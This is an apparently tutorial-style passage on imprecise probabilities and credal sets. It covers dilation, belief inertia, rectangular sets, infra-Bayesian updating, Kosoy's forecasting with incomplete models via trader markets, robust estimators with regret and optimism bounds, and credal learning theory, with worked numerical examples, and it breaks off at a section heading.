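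White thinks the news is irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads, but it is irrelevant only if x, the probability of X, is exactly 1/2. Someone who is 90% sure of X should become 90% sure of heads on seeing "X", and a committee whose members disagree about X should end up disagreeing about the coin. Hart and Titelbaum suggest that the example seems strange because people have poor intuitions about learning that two claims are both true or both false, even when the probabilities are precise.

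White also appeals to the principle of *reflection*, which says that your present opinion should match what you expect your future opinion to be. If you know that your probability for heads will be the interval from 0 to 1 whatever you see, then by this principle it should be that interval already. But each member of the set satisfies the principle, since the average of x and 1 − x is 1/2. The interval is the same after "X" and "not X", but the intervals alone don't show that any member that makes heads likely after "X" makes it equally unlikely after "not X".

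### Sets that evidence cannot narrow

Suppose a coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and the agent has no probabilities for the two hypotheses. Its set then includes every weight from 0 to 1 on the higher bias. The agent sees 80 heads and 20 tails, a lead of 60 heads, and conditioning multiplies the odds for 0.8 by 4⁶⁰ under every member of the set. But the odds ranged from zero to infinity, and multiplying that range by any positive number leaves it unchanged. The agent's forecast for the next toss therefore still ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, a result philosophers call *belief inertia*.

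Walley regarded a set that allows everything as a trivial model that shouldn't be expected to do much, and noted that slightly smaller sets can give reasonable results. For example, if the initial weight on a 0.8 chance of heads is between 0.01 and 0.99, seeing five more heads than tails raises the lower end to 0.91, and seeing ten more raises it to 0.9999. Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that the set that allows everything is never a legitimate state of belief.

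Leaving out the extreme weights is hard to justify. Many people adopt imprecise probabilities because they think beliefs should reflect only the evidence, and no evidence rules out a weight of 0.005. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses the view that the set should contain every distribution compatible with the evidence. According to *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, Vallinder and White both argue that inertia makes imprecise probabilities incompatible with the ideal of reflecting only the evidence, and the ways of escaping inertia seem to conflict with that ideal too. Bradley argues that the problem needn't trouble defenders of imprecise probabilities.

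One can start with no opinion about the next toss and still learn. In a model that Walley proposed in 1996, each distribution in the set corresponds to adding two imaginary tosses to the data, and the set covers every way of dividing them between heads and tails, including fractions. Laplace's rule is the case with one of each. After n real tosses with h heads, the forecast for heads runs from h/(n + 2) to (h + 2)/(n + 2). This interval is 0 to 1 before any real tosses and about 0.686 to 0.706 after 70 heads in 100 tosses. No evidence supports the choice of two imaginary tosses over some other number, but the choice matters less as data accumulate.

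### Good and bad forecasts on equal terms

Conditioning each distribution separately also discards information about which ones predicted the evidence. Diffractor and Vanessa (Appel and Kosoy) give an example in which two distributions, p and q, assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 to an observation. Conditioning on the observation treats p and q equally afterward, although p gave it fifty times the probability that q did.

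To see the effect on a decision, suppose the observation is a red light. If the light stays off, the agent gets 1 unit. If it comes on, the agent chooses between a risky act, worth 1 under p and 0 under q, and a safe act, worth 0.5 under both. After separate conditioning on the red light, the lower expectations are 0 and 0.5, so the agent plays safe. But if we evaluate whole plans in advance, the risky one is much better:

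| Plan if the light comes on | Under p | Under q | Lower expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky act | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.99 + 0 = 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Safe act | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.99 + 0.005 = 0.995 | 0.75 |

The choice hardly matters under q, because the light almost never comes on.

### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

Conditioning each distribution in the set separately can conflict with the best plan made in advance, even when all the distributions predict the evidence equally well. In an example by Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says.

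After tails, saying "tails" helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so we can fix that part of the plan. What remains is the answer after heads:

| Answer after heads | Expected utility in COPY | In REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" with probability 1/4 | 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625 | 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625 | 0.625 |

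"Tails" is the better of the two definite answers. But suppose the coin lands heads and the agent conditions each environment separately. Each answer now gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both have a lower expectation of 0 and the agent is indifferent. It has lost *dynamic consistency*, which requires the choice after an observation to match the best advance plan.

An agent with a trustworthy source of random numbers can do better still. If it says "heads" with probability r after heads, it expects 0.5 + 0.5r in COPY and 0.75 − 0.5r in REVERSE HEADS. These are equal at r = 1/4, which gives the guarantee of 0.625 in the last row. But randomizing doesn't remove the inconsistency. After separate conditioning, the agent would choose r = 1/2, which guarantees only 0.5 in advance.

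A commenter on the example proposes raising the reward under REVERSE HEADS for saying "heads" after heads from 0 to 0.1, which turns the tie into a reversal. In advance, "tails" still guarantees 0.5, and "heads" now guarantees 0.3. After separate conditioning, however, "heads" guarantees 0.1 and "tails" guarantees 0, so the agent says "heads".

### Keeping only the best forecasters

One remedy is to keep only the members that gave the evidence the highest probability and condition those on it. Gilboa and Schmeidler studied this *maximum-likelihood updating* in 1993. When the red light comes on, the agent discards q and takes the risky act. The rule doesn't help with the painted coin or with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, because all members give the evidence the same probability in those cases.

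This rule removes inertia too abruptly. If the coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, a single head eliminates every member of the set except the one that is certain the bias is 0.8. If the agent reapplies the rule to all its data after each toss, it is certain of one bias or the other whenever the numbers of heads and tails differ, and returns to complete ignorance whenever they are equal. If it instead discards members permanently, the first toss fixes its opinion for good.

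More data don't always make the rule safe either. In *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty*, Cheng (2022) gives an example in which Netflix can recommend a standard film, which each user likes with probability 1/2, or a personalized one. If the personalized film suits this group of users, each likes it with probability at least 0.6, and the exact probability may vary between users in unknown ways. If it doesn't suit them, each likes it with probability 1/3. A maximin agent without data recommends the standard film.

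Suppose the film doesn't suit the group, and 100 of 300 users like it. The true distribution gives this exact sequence of responses a probability of (1/3)¹⁰⁰ × (2/3)²⁰⁰. The other possibility includes a distribution under which the 100 users who liked the film were certain to like it and each of the others had a 0.6 probability of liking it. That distribution gives the sequence a probability of 0.4²⁰⁰, which is about 2,200 times as high. The agent therefore discards the true distribution, concludes that future users will like the film with a probability of at least 0.6, and recommends it. It gets 1/3 per user instead of the 1/2 it would have got by ignoring the data, and a larger sample makes the mistake more likely. Cheng shows that Bayesian averaging can fail in the same way.

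Separate conditioning avoids this mistake because the agent learns nothing about new users from past ones. Users are independent under each distribution, so past responses don't change the forecasts for new users. The agent keeps recommending the standard film even if everyone likes the personalized one.

### When is using data no worse than ignoring it?

Cheng asks which updating rules guarantee that a maximin agent's expected utility under the true distribution is at least as high with data as without. The updated set is always a subset of the original one. For choices between an uncertain act and a sure payoff, the guarantee holds if and only if the updated set *accommodates* the truth. A set accommodates the truth when the true forecast for future outcomes lies in the closed convex hull of the set's forecasts.

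Accommodating the truth is enough. Removing members from the set cannot reduce the uncertain act's lower expectation, so an agent that would take the act without data also takes it with data. The two decisions therefore differ only when the agent gives up the sure payoff after seeing the data. In that case the act's lower expectation over the updated set is at least the sure payoff, and the act's true expected utility is at least as high as that lower expectation.

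With two uncertain acts, this argument fails. Let f pay 10 if event A happens and g pay 10 if it doesn't, and suppose the data narrow the probability of A from the interval 0.3–0.6 to 0.45–0.6:

| | Lower expectation without data | Lower expectation with data | Expected utility if A's probability is 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| g | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

After seeing the data, the agent switches from g to f, although g is better and the updated set contains the truth. Cheng proves that no rule can exclude such cases for all decisions unless it narrows the set to a single distribution. A weaker guarantee holds for every decision problem. If the updated set accommodates the truth, the agent's true expected utility is at least the maximin value it had before it saw the data, which is 4 here.

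To keep the truth in the set, Cheng proposes a procedure based on averages:

1. Pretend that all users have the same probability of liking the film, and calculate an ordinary confidence interval for it.
2. For each distribution in the original set, average its probabilities over the users in the sample.
3. Keep the distribution if this average lies in the interval.

With 100 likes from 300 users, the 95% interval is about 0.28 to 0.39. This excludes every distribution under which the film suits the group, and the agent keeps the standard film. With 210 likes, the interval is about 0.65 to 0.75, and the agent switches to the personalized film. With 5 likes from 10 users, the interval is so wide that both possibilities survive, so the agent stays with the standard film. Cheng proves that the updated set accommodates the truth with at least the confidence level chosen in the first step, even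 though users may differ. (With yes-or-no responses, making users' probabilities unequal without changing their average reduces the variance of the number of likes.)

These guarantees assume that updating only removes members from the set. They do not cover the painted coin, because conditioning there changes the members' forecasts for heads and widens the range of those forecasts.

### Sets that make separate conditioning consistent

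The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider took a different approach in 2003. They kept separate conditioning but restricted the sets to which it applies. A set is *rectangular* if one can freely recombine its parts, taking the probabilities of the observations from one member and the conditional distribution after each observation from any other member. For a rectangular set K,

L(f) = min over p in K of Σₑ p(e)·L(f|e),

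where L(f|e) is the lower expectation of f after conditioning every member on e. If one continuation has a higher lower expectation than another after some observation, switching to it can therefore never reduce the lower expectation of the whole plan, so the agent has no reason to depart from its best plan. For other sets, the left side can be larger than the right, because the worst members after different observations may not fit together into a single member of K.

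An agent can make any set rectangular by adding all the recombinations, but this may discard what it knew. For the painted coin, it has to add a distribution under which the coin is certain to land heads whether "X" or "not X" shows. The probability of heads then ranges from 0 to 1 before the toss as well, so there is no dilation and reflection holds. But the agent no longer knows that the coin is fair, so it refuses the favourable bet from the start.

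For COPY and REVERSE HEADS, the agent has to add an environment that behaves like COPY after heads and like REVERSE HEADS after tails, and another that does the opposite. The lower expectation of saying "tails" after heads then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the same as for saying "heads". This makes the agent consistent, because it is now indifferent in advance too, but only by discarding the information that favoured "tails".

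Rectangularity suits hypotheses that leave the parts unconnected, such as "on every toss, the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever has happened before". It doesn't suit "the coin has one fixed but unknown bias", which connects all the tosses. An agent with a rectangular set can still learn if the permitted interval depends on the history, as in Walley's model with two imaginary tosses. But whether a set is rectangular depends on which observations will arrive and in what order, so the agent has to know both when it chooses the set.

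### Counting what would have happened otherwise

The infra-Bayesian update leaves the set as it is and stores more information about each member. A member becomes a pair (m, b). The first part, m, is a *measure*, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be one. The second part, b, is the expected utility that the agent would have obtained on histories that did not occur. To update on an observation e, the agent

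1. deletes from m everything incompatible with e, without rescaling the rest, and
2. adds to b the expected utility that its plan would have produced on the part it deleted.

An act's value under a member is its expected utility under m, plus b. The agent takes the smallest such value over the set, as before.

In the coin example, the original members are ordinary distributions with b = 0. Suppose the agent planned to say "tails" after tails, and the coin lands heads:

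| Environment | Measure left on heads | Off-history term b | Value of "heads" | Value of "tails" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COPY | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Lower expectation | | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

These values match those from before the toss, so the agent says "tails". The values before and after updating always match, because the measure and the off-history term together account for the plan's whole expected utility.

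To make the updated set comparable to an ordinary credal set, Kosoy and Appel then rescale it so that a payoff of 0 after the observation has a lower expectation of 0 and a payoff of 1 has a lower expectation of 1. Here, those lower expectations are 0.25 and 0.75, so the agent subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.5. "Heads" is then worth 0 and "tails" 0.5, which keeps their order the same. The rescaling is impossible if the two lower expectations are equal. This happens when the observation had probability zero under the worst member, so nothing the agent does now can improve its guarantee.

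Both parts of the pair are necessary. When the red light comes on, the measures have totals of 0.5 under p and 0.01 under q. If the agent used only these measures, the lower expectation would be 0 for the risky act and 0.005 for the safe one, so the agent would choose the safe act. Both of these values come from q, which gave the red light a probability of only 0.01. Adding the off-history terms, 0.5 under p and 0.99 under q, restores the advance values of 0.99 for the risky act and 0.75 for the safe one, and the agent takes the risky act.

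The update also prevents dilation from changing the agent's decision about the painted coin. Suppose the plan is to bet on heads whichever claim shows. After "X" shows, betting adds 1.05x − 0.5 to the agent's value, and the off-history term is 0.55 − 1.05x. The sum is 0.05 for every x. Refusing would leave only the off-history term, which is −0.5 when x = 1, so the agent bets.

Inertia loses much of its force too. Let the agent see one toss of the coin with bias 0.2 or 0.8 and then bet one unit at even odds on the next. As with the two coins that shared an unknown bias, copying the first result is worth 0.36 either way. Separate conditioning on a head leaves the forecast at 0.2 to 0.8, so the agent refuses to bet. With the infra-Bayesian update, the values are:

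| Bias | Measure left | Off-history term | Bet on heads | Refuse | Bet on tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.12 | 0.36 | −0.12 | −0.60 |
| Lower expectation | | | 0.36 | −0.12 | −0.60 |

The agent bets on heads in response to the evidence, although its set has not narrowed and still includes a distribution that is certain of the lower bias. If the set allowed the bias to change arbitrarily between tosses, the best advance plan would be not to bet, and the agent would follow that plan after updating.

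Free information can't lower the guarantee of an agent that updates this way, since ignoring the information is one of the plans it could have chosen. But this guarantee is calculated before the observation. An agent in COPY that sees heads and says "tails" is certain to get 0. Its guarantee of 0.5 is the average of this 0 and the 1 it would have got after tails.

### The price of consistency

To calculate the off-history terms, the agent has to know what it would have done on histories that did not occur and how much utility that would have produced. This can be as hard as working out the entire plan in advance. A Bayesian with a single distribution can skip this calculation, because the off-history term is the same for every act and cancels out when acts are compared.

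The update also depends on the utility function, so two agents with the same initial set and evidence but different goals can end up with different sets. It even depends on the agent's own mistakes. If the agent was committed to saying "heads" after tails, the off-history terms are 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "heads" is then worth at least 0.25 and saying "tails" at least 0, so the best answer changes from "tails" to "heads".

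The update also does not always favour the members that predicted the evidence. If the agent gets 0 instead of 1 when the red light stays off, the off-history terms are zero and the agent plays safe, just as it would with the measures alone. Playing safe is also the best advance plan, because the agent expects almost nothing under q and the safe act adds 0.005, but that is an odd reason to ignore a fiftyfold difference in how well the members predicted the evidence.

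The commenter who changed the payoff in REVERSE HEADS to 0.1 was objecting to dynamic consistency. Once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" guarantees 0.1 and saying "tails" guarantees nothing, so the commenter asks why the agent should follow a plan it made before it knew the result. Kosoy replies that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, which ties present beliefs to an earlier prior that is just as subjective. She values consistency because the guarantees she wants for a learning algorithm are defined from the starting point, and an agent that abandons its plan may lose them.

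This is a good reason for a designer who wants an algorithm to perform well over all the histories it might meet, but a weaker one for an agent that has come to distrust its original set. Kosoy accepts that an agent may sometimes have reason to trust its later judgement more than its earlier judgement. Her example is an agent that learns from running computations as well as from observing the world. Its beliefs about the world may change in ways that the usual rule does not allow, unless it includes the results of the computations among the observations it updates on.

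## Predicting from partial descriptions of the environment

Suppose an agent only makes forecasts, and nothing it does affects the data. It has no earlier plan to keep to, so the conflict between updating and planning doesn't arise. But it may have many credal sets, and it has to learn from the data which of them contain the true distribution.

### Why sets don't get posterior weights

Bayes' rule requires each hypothesis to give the data a single probability. The hypothesis that every odd-numbered bit is 0 doesn't, because it is the set of all distributions in which those bits are 0. After 100 bits in which all the odd ones were 0, the probabilities that these distributions give the data range from 0 to 1. Using the highest probability would favour large sets, since the set of all distributions always scores 1, while the hypothesis of a fair coin scores 2⁻¹⁰⁰ even if it is true. Using the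 lowest would reduce the weight of the odd-bits hypothesis to zero at the first even bit. Posterior weights also have to add up to one, as if only one hypothesis could be true, but "every odd bit is 0" and "no three even bits in a row are 1" may both be true.

Replacing each set with a mean gives it a likelihood, but can make the agent discard a correct pattern. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the odd bits are 0 and the even bits are fair coin tosses, and let H₂ be the hypothesis that every bit is independently 0 with probability 0.9. Suppose the odd bits are actually all 0, and the even bits are 0 nine times out of ten, in a pattern that neither hypothesis describes. In a typical run of ten odd and ten even bits, H₁ gives the data a probability of 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098, and H₂ gives them 0.9¹⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0135. The odds for H₂ therefore rise about fourteenfold every twenty bits. The mixture ends up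 giving each odd bit a probability of 0.1 of being 1, although every odd bit so far has been 0. H₁ loses because it treats the even bits as fair coin tosses, an assumption that the original hypothesis about the odd bits did not require.

### One forecaster for every true set

Kosoy (2017) proves in *Forecasting using incomplete models* that a forecaster can avoid this. For any countable collection of convex sets of distributions over infinite sequences, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability one to any set M in the collection that contains the true distribution. If several sets contain it, the forecasts converge to each of them. The next observation may even depend on the forecast, as it does with a contrary coin, as long as the true distribution is in M.

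The forecast after n observations is a distribution over the whole future, and the theorem compares it with M after every member of M has been conditioned on those observations. The earlier objections to conditioning each member separately matter less here, because the agent can learn by comparing sets without narrowing any of them. If the collection contains "the bias is 0.2" and "the bias is 0.8" as separate hypotheses, the forecast converges to the true one. If it contains only the set of all mixtures of the two, belief inertia keeps that set from narrowing, and the theorem guarantees only a forecast between 0.2 and 0.8.

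Kosoy measures convergence by the *Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance*. This is the largest difference between the expected values that two distributions give to any payoff whose size and steepness add up to at most 1. Steepness is how fast the payoff changes from one sequence to another, where sequences are close if they first differ far in the future. The distance from a forecast to a set is its distance to the nearest member. On a fixed scale, this distance would go to zero automatically, because the forecast and the set match on everything that has already happened. So Kosoy restarts the scale at each step. In her example, two futures are at distance 1 if they differ in the next bit, and at distance 2⁻ʲ if they first differ j places later.

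For the odd-bits set, let d be the distance of the forecast from the set. A ticket that pays 1 if the bit j places after the next one is 1 has a size of 1 and a steepness of 2ʲ. If that bit is odd-numbered, every member of the set values the ticket at 0, so

forecast probability that the bit is 1 ≤ (1 + 2ʲ)·d.

When d = 0.001 and the next bit is odd-numbered, the forecast gives it a probability of at most 0.002 of being 1. Four places later the bound is 0.017, and ten places later it exceeds 1 and is uninformative. As d goes to zero, the forecast becomes accurate at any fixed number of places ahead. But the forecaster may never come to believe that *all* future odd bits will be 0, so this convergence is weaker than that in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. A different choice of scale can make the forecaster reliable further ahead, though still not over the infinite future.

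An incomplete model can constrain observations without selecting particular bits. For example, it might require the next observation, a number from 0 to 3, to be odd. Another might require each of three possible observations to always have a probability of at least 0.1, which is true of any process seen through a sensor that outputs a uniformly random value 30% of the time.

### Setting prices that no trader can beat

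Kosoy's proof treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. Each incomplete model has *traders*, programs that bet against forecasts outside the set.

If the market forecasts only the next bit, its forecast p is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the bit is 1. Before each odd bit, a trader for the odd-bits set sells p tickets. A second trader, representing the false hypothesis that every bit has a probability of at least 0.6 of being 1, buys 0.6 − p tickets when the price is below 0.6. The market balances at p = 0.3, where the first trader sells 0.3 tickets and the second buys 0.3. The bit is 0, so the first trader gains 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 units and the second loses the same amount. The second trader's budget is limited, so its losses eventually force it to buy less. Once it can buy only a tenth as much at each price, the balancing price falls to 0.06/1.1 ≈ 0.055.

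If the traders' demand changes continuously with the price, the forecaster can always find a price at which they can't gain as a group. If they want to buy at every price, the forecaster sets the price to 1, where no buyer can profit. If they want to sell at every price, it sets the price to 0, where no seller can profit. Otherwise, it chooses a price in between at which purchases and sales balance.

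This would fail if traders did not have to be continuous. A trader that buys a ticket when the price is below 1/2 and sells one otherwise would gain at least half a unit every time against a contrary coin. A continuous trader has to reduce its bets to zero at some price near 1/2, and the forecaster can set that price.

Kosoy's traders may bet on any feature of the future, so the forecaster has to find a probability distribution over whole futures. The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan fixed-point theorem guarantees that some distribution gives probability only to futures in which the traders' combined bet pays the most. The price of the bet is its expected payoff under that distribution, so the price equals the most the bet can pay.

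To handle infinitely many traders, the proof limits how much each can lose and gives them weights that shrink quickly along the list. With Kosoy's weights, the traders' weighted losses always total less than 2.71 units. The weighted group never makes a net gain, so no trader's weighted gain can exceed the others' weighted losses. A trader with a weight of 1/100 can therefore gain at most 271 units.

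The remaining step is to design traders that would gain without limit if the forecast stayed away from a true set. Suppose the forecast is a distance r from the set M, and the trader tolerates a distance of ε. If r is greater than ε, a hyperplane separates the forecast from M because M is convex, so the trader can make a bet that is worth more than its price under every member of M. Kosoy shows that the trader can keep the size of this bet to at most r − ε and still expect a gain of at least (r − ε)·r/2, whichever member of M is true. The bet therefore shrinks to nothing as r falls to ε, which keeps the demand continuous, and the expected gain is always at least ε/2 times the size of the bet.

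If M contains the truth, the trader's total losses therefore stay bounded with probability one. If the sizes of its bets had an infinite sum, its gains would be unbounded, which the prices prevent. So the sum is finite, and the forecast's distance from M eventually stays below any given number greater than ε. Each set has one trader for each tolerance ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the distance goes to zero.

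Bets on the distant future take a long time to settle, so a trader could make many of them before learning how any turned out. Kosoy's traders avoid this by not betting again until the possible outcomes of all their earlier bets differ by at most one unit.

The trader's bet requires the hypothesis to be convex. Suppose a hypothesis allows only biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and the forecast is 0.5. Buying a ticket on the next toss loses on average if the bias is 0.2, and selling one loses on average if it is 0.8, so no bet on the toss has a positive expected gain under both biases.

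### Where the construction comes from

Kosoy took the method from logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2017 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Logical induction also sets prices so that no trader with a limited budget can gain without limit. Kosoy replaces mathematical claims with random observations, and prices for finitely many claims with a distribution over infinite sequences. In 2005, Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer had used a similar idea in *defensive forecasting*, where the forecast is a single probability for the next yes-or-no observation. Kosoy adds to both methods a way to turn any convex set into traders that enforce it.

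Her theorem shows that a forecaster exists, but gives no program for it and no bound on how long convergence takes. She doesn't discuss how much computation the forecaster needs, except to note that it always needs more than the ordinary hypotheses it learns from.

### Can a Bayesian mixture learn part of a pattern?

A Bayesian can repair the example with H₁ and H₂ by adding a third hypothesis, "the odd bits are 0, and the even bits have whatever probabilities my mixture gives them". On the even bits the mixture is the weighted average of H₁ and H₂, so this definition isn't circular. The third hypothesis has the same log loss as the mixture on even bits and none on odd bits. If its prior weight is 1/1000, the log-loss bound limits the mixture's total loss on odd bits to ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats. Each time the mixture gives an odd 0 a probability of 0.9, it loses about 0.105 nats, so it can do this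 at most 65 times. Researchers in online learning call hypotheses that predict only some of the time *sleeping experts*. Kosoy notes that her main example, in which every second bit copies the one before, belongs to this setting if only the next bit matters.

Solomonoff's mixture need not contain a hypothesis that refers to the mixture itself. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied sequences in which each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it. They used the mixture's own predictions to choose the odd-numbered bits, and constructed a sequence on which Solomonoff's original version of the mixture never fully learns the copying rule. In that version, the probabilities of the next bit being 0 and 1 may add up to less than one. When they are normalized to add up to one, the mixture eventually learns any computable rule that correctly predicts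 some of the bits, whatever determines the others.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, extends this to rules that give a lower and an upper bound for the probability of the next bit. The mixture in this case covers all programs that can consult a reflective oracle, so a hypothesis in the class may use the mixture's own forecasts. The proof compares the mixture with a corrected version of itself, which moves any forecast outside the permitted interval to the nearest end. Wherever the true probability lies in the interval, this correction reduces the expected log loss. The log-loss bound limits the total reduction, and therefore limits how often the mixture can stray. If dₜ is the forecast's distance from the interval at time t, then

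expected value of (d₁² + d₂² + …) ≤ (K + C)·(ln 2)/2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the bounds and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, the sum is at most about 34.7, so the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,470.

Averaging over hypotheses can therefore learn an incomplete model if the class of hypotheses is rich enough to include corrections to the agent's own forecasts. Kusum's result also gives an error bound, which Kosoy's theorem lacks. But Kusum's result covers only bounds on the next bit or a fixed number of coming bits, while Kosoy's theorem covers arbitrary convex sets. Kusum's result also relies on an oracle that no program can compute.

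### An estimator that a computer can run

Appel and Kosoy (2025) build a computable betting market with explicit error bounds in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Their *Robust Universal Estimator* takes a finite list of models, the number of rounds T and a payoff between 0 and 1 for each possible outcome. A model assigns to each action a convex set of distributions over finitely many outcomes. In every round, the estimator outputs one distribution for each action. Its guarantees hold however the agent chooses its actions, so we can study it as a pure forecaster by allowing only one action.

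Each model has a bettor, and the bettors' wealth takes the place of posterior weights. If the forecast lies in a model's set, that model's bettor doesn't bet. Otherwise it bets as if the truth were the member of the set nearest to the forecast. Nearness here means *Hellinger distance*, whose square is 1 − Σ√(p(x)·q(x)) for distributions p and q. If q is the forecast, p is the nearest member and o is the outcome, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

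√(p(o)/q(o)) + (squared distance between p and q).

Suppose the forecast gives an event a probability of 0.5 and a model requires at least 0.9. The nearest member of the model gives it 0.9, and the squared distance is about 0.106. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.447 if the event happens and by 0.553 if it doesn't. The bet is fair at the market's prices because these multipliers average to 1 under the forecast. But if the true probability is 0.9, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth grows by about 0.27 per round on average. A bettor that started with 1/2000 of all the wealth would typically own all of it after about 28 rounds. The estimator chooses its forecasts so that total wealth never changes, so it can't keep forecasting 0.5 for that long.

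Appel and Kosoy prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distances between the forecasts and any true model's set add up to at most ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of models. For 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 12.2, however many rounds there are.

To handle an infinite class, one can choose finitely many models such that every other model is close to one of them, then slightly enlarge the set of each chosen model. If any model in the class is true, at least one enlarged model is also true, so the estimator can run on the enlarged models alone. This wouldn't work with single distributions, because a distribution near the true one is still false.

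### Accurate but too optimistic

A forecast can lie inside a true set and still overestimate the payoff. In an example from Appel and Kosoy, an action pays at least 0.7 according to a true model. The action always pays 0.8, but the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. This prediction counts as perfectly accurate under the model, since 0.9 is also at least 0.7, but it is 0.1 too high in every round. They call the estimator's total overestimates minus its total underestimates its *optimism*. Optimism matters when an agent uses the estimates to choose actions.

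Appel and Kosoy warn that an estimator that averages past outcomes may have optimism that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Suppose an action pays 1 in the first half of the rounds and 0 in the second half, and the only model allows any distribution of payoffs. The average is right in the first half. In the second half, it falls slowly from 1 towards 1/2 while the true payoff is 0. The overestimate in round t of the second half is about (T/2)/t, and these overestimates add up to about (T/2)·ln 2 ≈ 0.35T. More data doesn't help, because a longer first half makes the average fall more slowly.

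Predicting the most recent payoff instead would limit optimism in this problem. Each overestimate is a drop from one payoff to the next, and because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the drops can total at most 1 more than the rises. But if a fair coin determines the payoff, the estimator predicts one outcome with certainty in every round, even though a model correctly describes the coin, and its squared distance from the truth is always 0.29.

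The Robust Universal Estimator limits optimism by adding a *pessimistic bettor*, which gains wealth when the payoff is below the forecast and loses it when the payoff is above. Since the market conserves total wealth, this bettor can't keep gaining, so the forecasts can't stay too high on average. In the example with two halves, no model's bettor opposes the pessimistic one, and the estimator predicts 0 from the start. (This ignores a further bettor with a tiny share of the wealth, which prevents division by zero.) The estimate is much too low in the first half, but the pessimistic bettor limits only overestimates. If a true model guaranteed at least 0.7, its bettor would bet against forecasts below that.

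With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimator's optimism is at most √T·(2√(ln 2) + √(2·ln(1/δ))). For δ = 0.01, the comparison with averaging is:

| Rounds | Optimism of averaging in the example | Upper bound for the Robust Universal Estimator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 347 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 3,466 | 470 |
| 1,000,000 | about 347,000 | 4,700 |

Per round, the bound falls from 0.149 to 0.0047, while averaging remains about 0.35 too high.

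### Credal sets from several training sets

In supervised learning, a program learns a rule that predicts labels from inputs, such as a diagnosis from a patient's test results. The standard theory assumes that one distribution generates all the data. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) considers a learner with several training sets, each from a different distribution, and new data from yet another. The learner uses the training sets to build a credal set that should contain the new distribution.

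One method fits a distribution to each training set, allows a fixed share of the data to come from any source, and takes the convex hull of the results. Another takes each observed label's smallest nonzero frequency in any training set as a lower bound on that label's probability. In an example from Caprio and colleagues, the first training set contains the labels 4, 5 and 6 three times each, and the second contains six 5s and two 6s. The lower bounds are 1/3 for 4, 1/3 for 5 and 1/4 for 6. But the label 4 never occurs in the second training set, so that set's frequencies violate the bound for 4. If the new data had the same distribution as the second training set, the credal set would probably not contain it. The first method avoids this problem because its hull contains every fitted distribution.

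Caprio and colleagues then bound the error of a rule learned from the new data. They assume that:

- the n new data points are independent draws from one distribution P in the credal set;
- the learner chooses from a finite number N of rules and picks one with the fewest errors on these n points;
- at least one of the rules makes no errors under P (this is what "realizable" means in this field).

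With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error rate under P is then at most

(ln N + ln(1/δ))/n.

For a million rules, 1,000 data points and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.7%. If no rule is perfect, a similar bound limits how much worse the chosen rule is than the best one, but with the same numbers it is 18.7 percentage points.

These classical bounds hold for any P and don't use the credal set. Caprio and colleagues use the set to prove a tighter bound, which roughly replaces N with the number of rules that make errors under at least one corner of the set. The improvement is likely to be small, because a rule that makes no errors under any corner makes none under any distribution in the set, and few classes contain many such rules. Even if half of the million rules made no errors, the bound would fall only from 1.68% to 1.61%.

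The credal set is more useful when the learned rule has to work under a different distribution Q from the same set. If any two distributions in the set are within η of each other in total variation distance, the error rate under Q is at most η higher than the bound for P. With η = 0.1, the bound is 11.7% for every distribution in the set. This result requires the set to contain both P and Q. Caprio and colleagues leave for future work a proof that a set built from training data is likely to contain the true distribution. If the set doesn't contain both P and Q, the classical bound for P still holds, but the learner has no guarantee for Q.

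## Acting and learning with a class of credal sets

A forecaster sees every outcome however badly it predicts, but an agent sees only the outcomes of the actions it takes, so it may have to give up some payoff to learn what its other actions would do. Appel and Kosoy built their betting-market estimator for this problem and use it to prove how well an agent can do when its hypotheses are credal sets.

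### What a model guarantees

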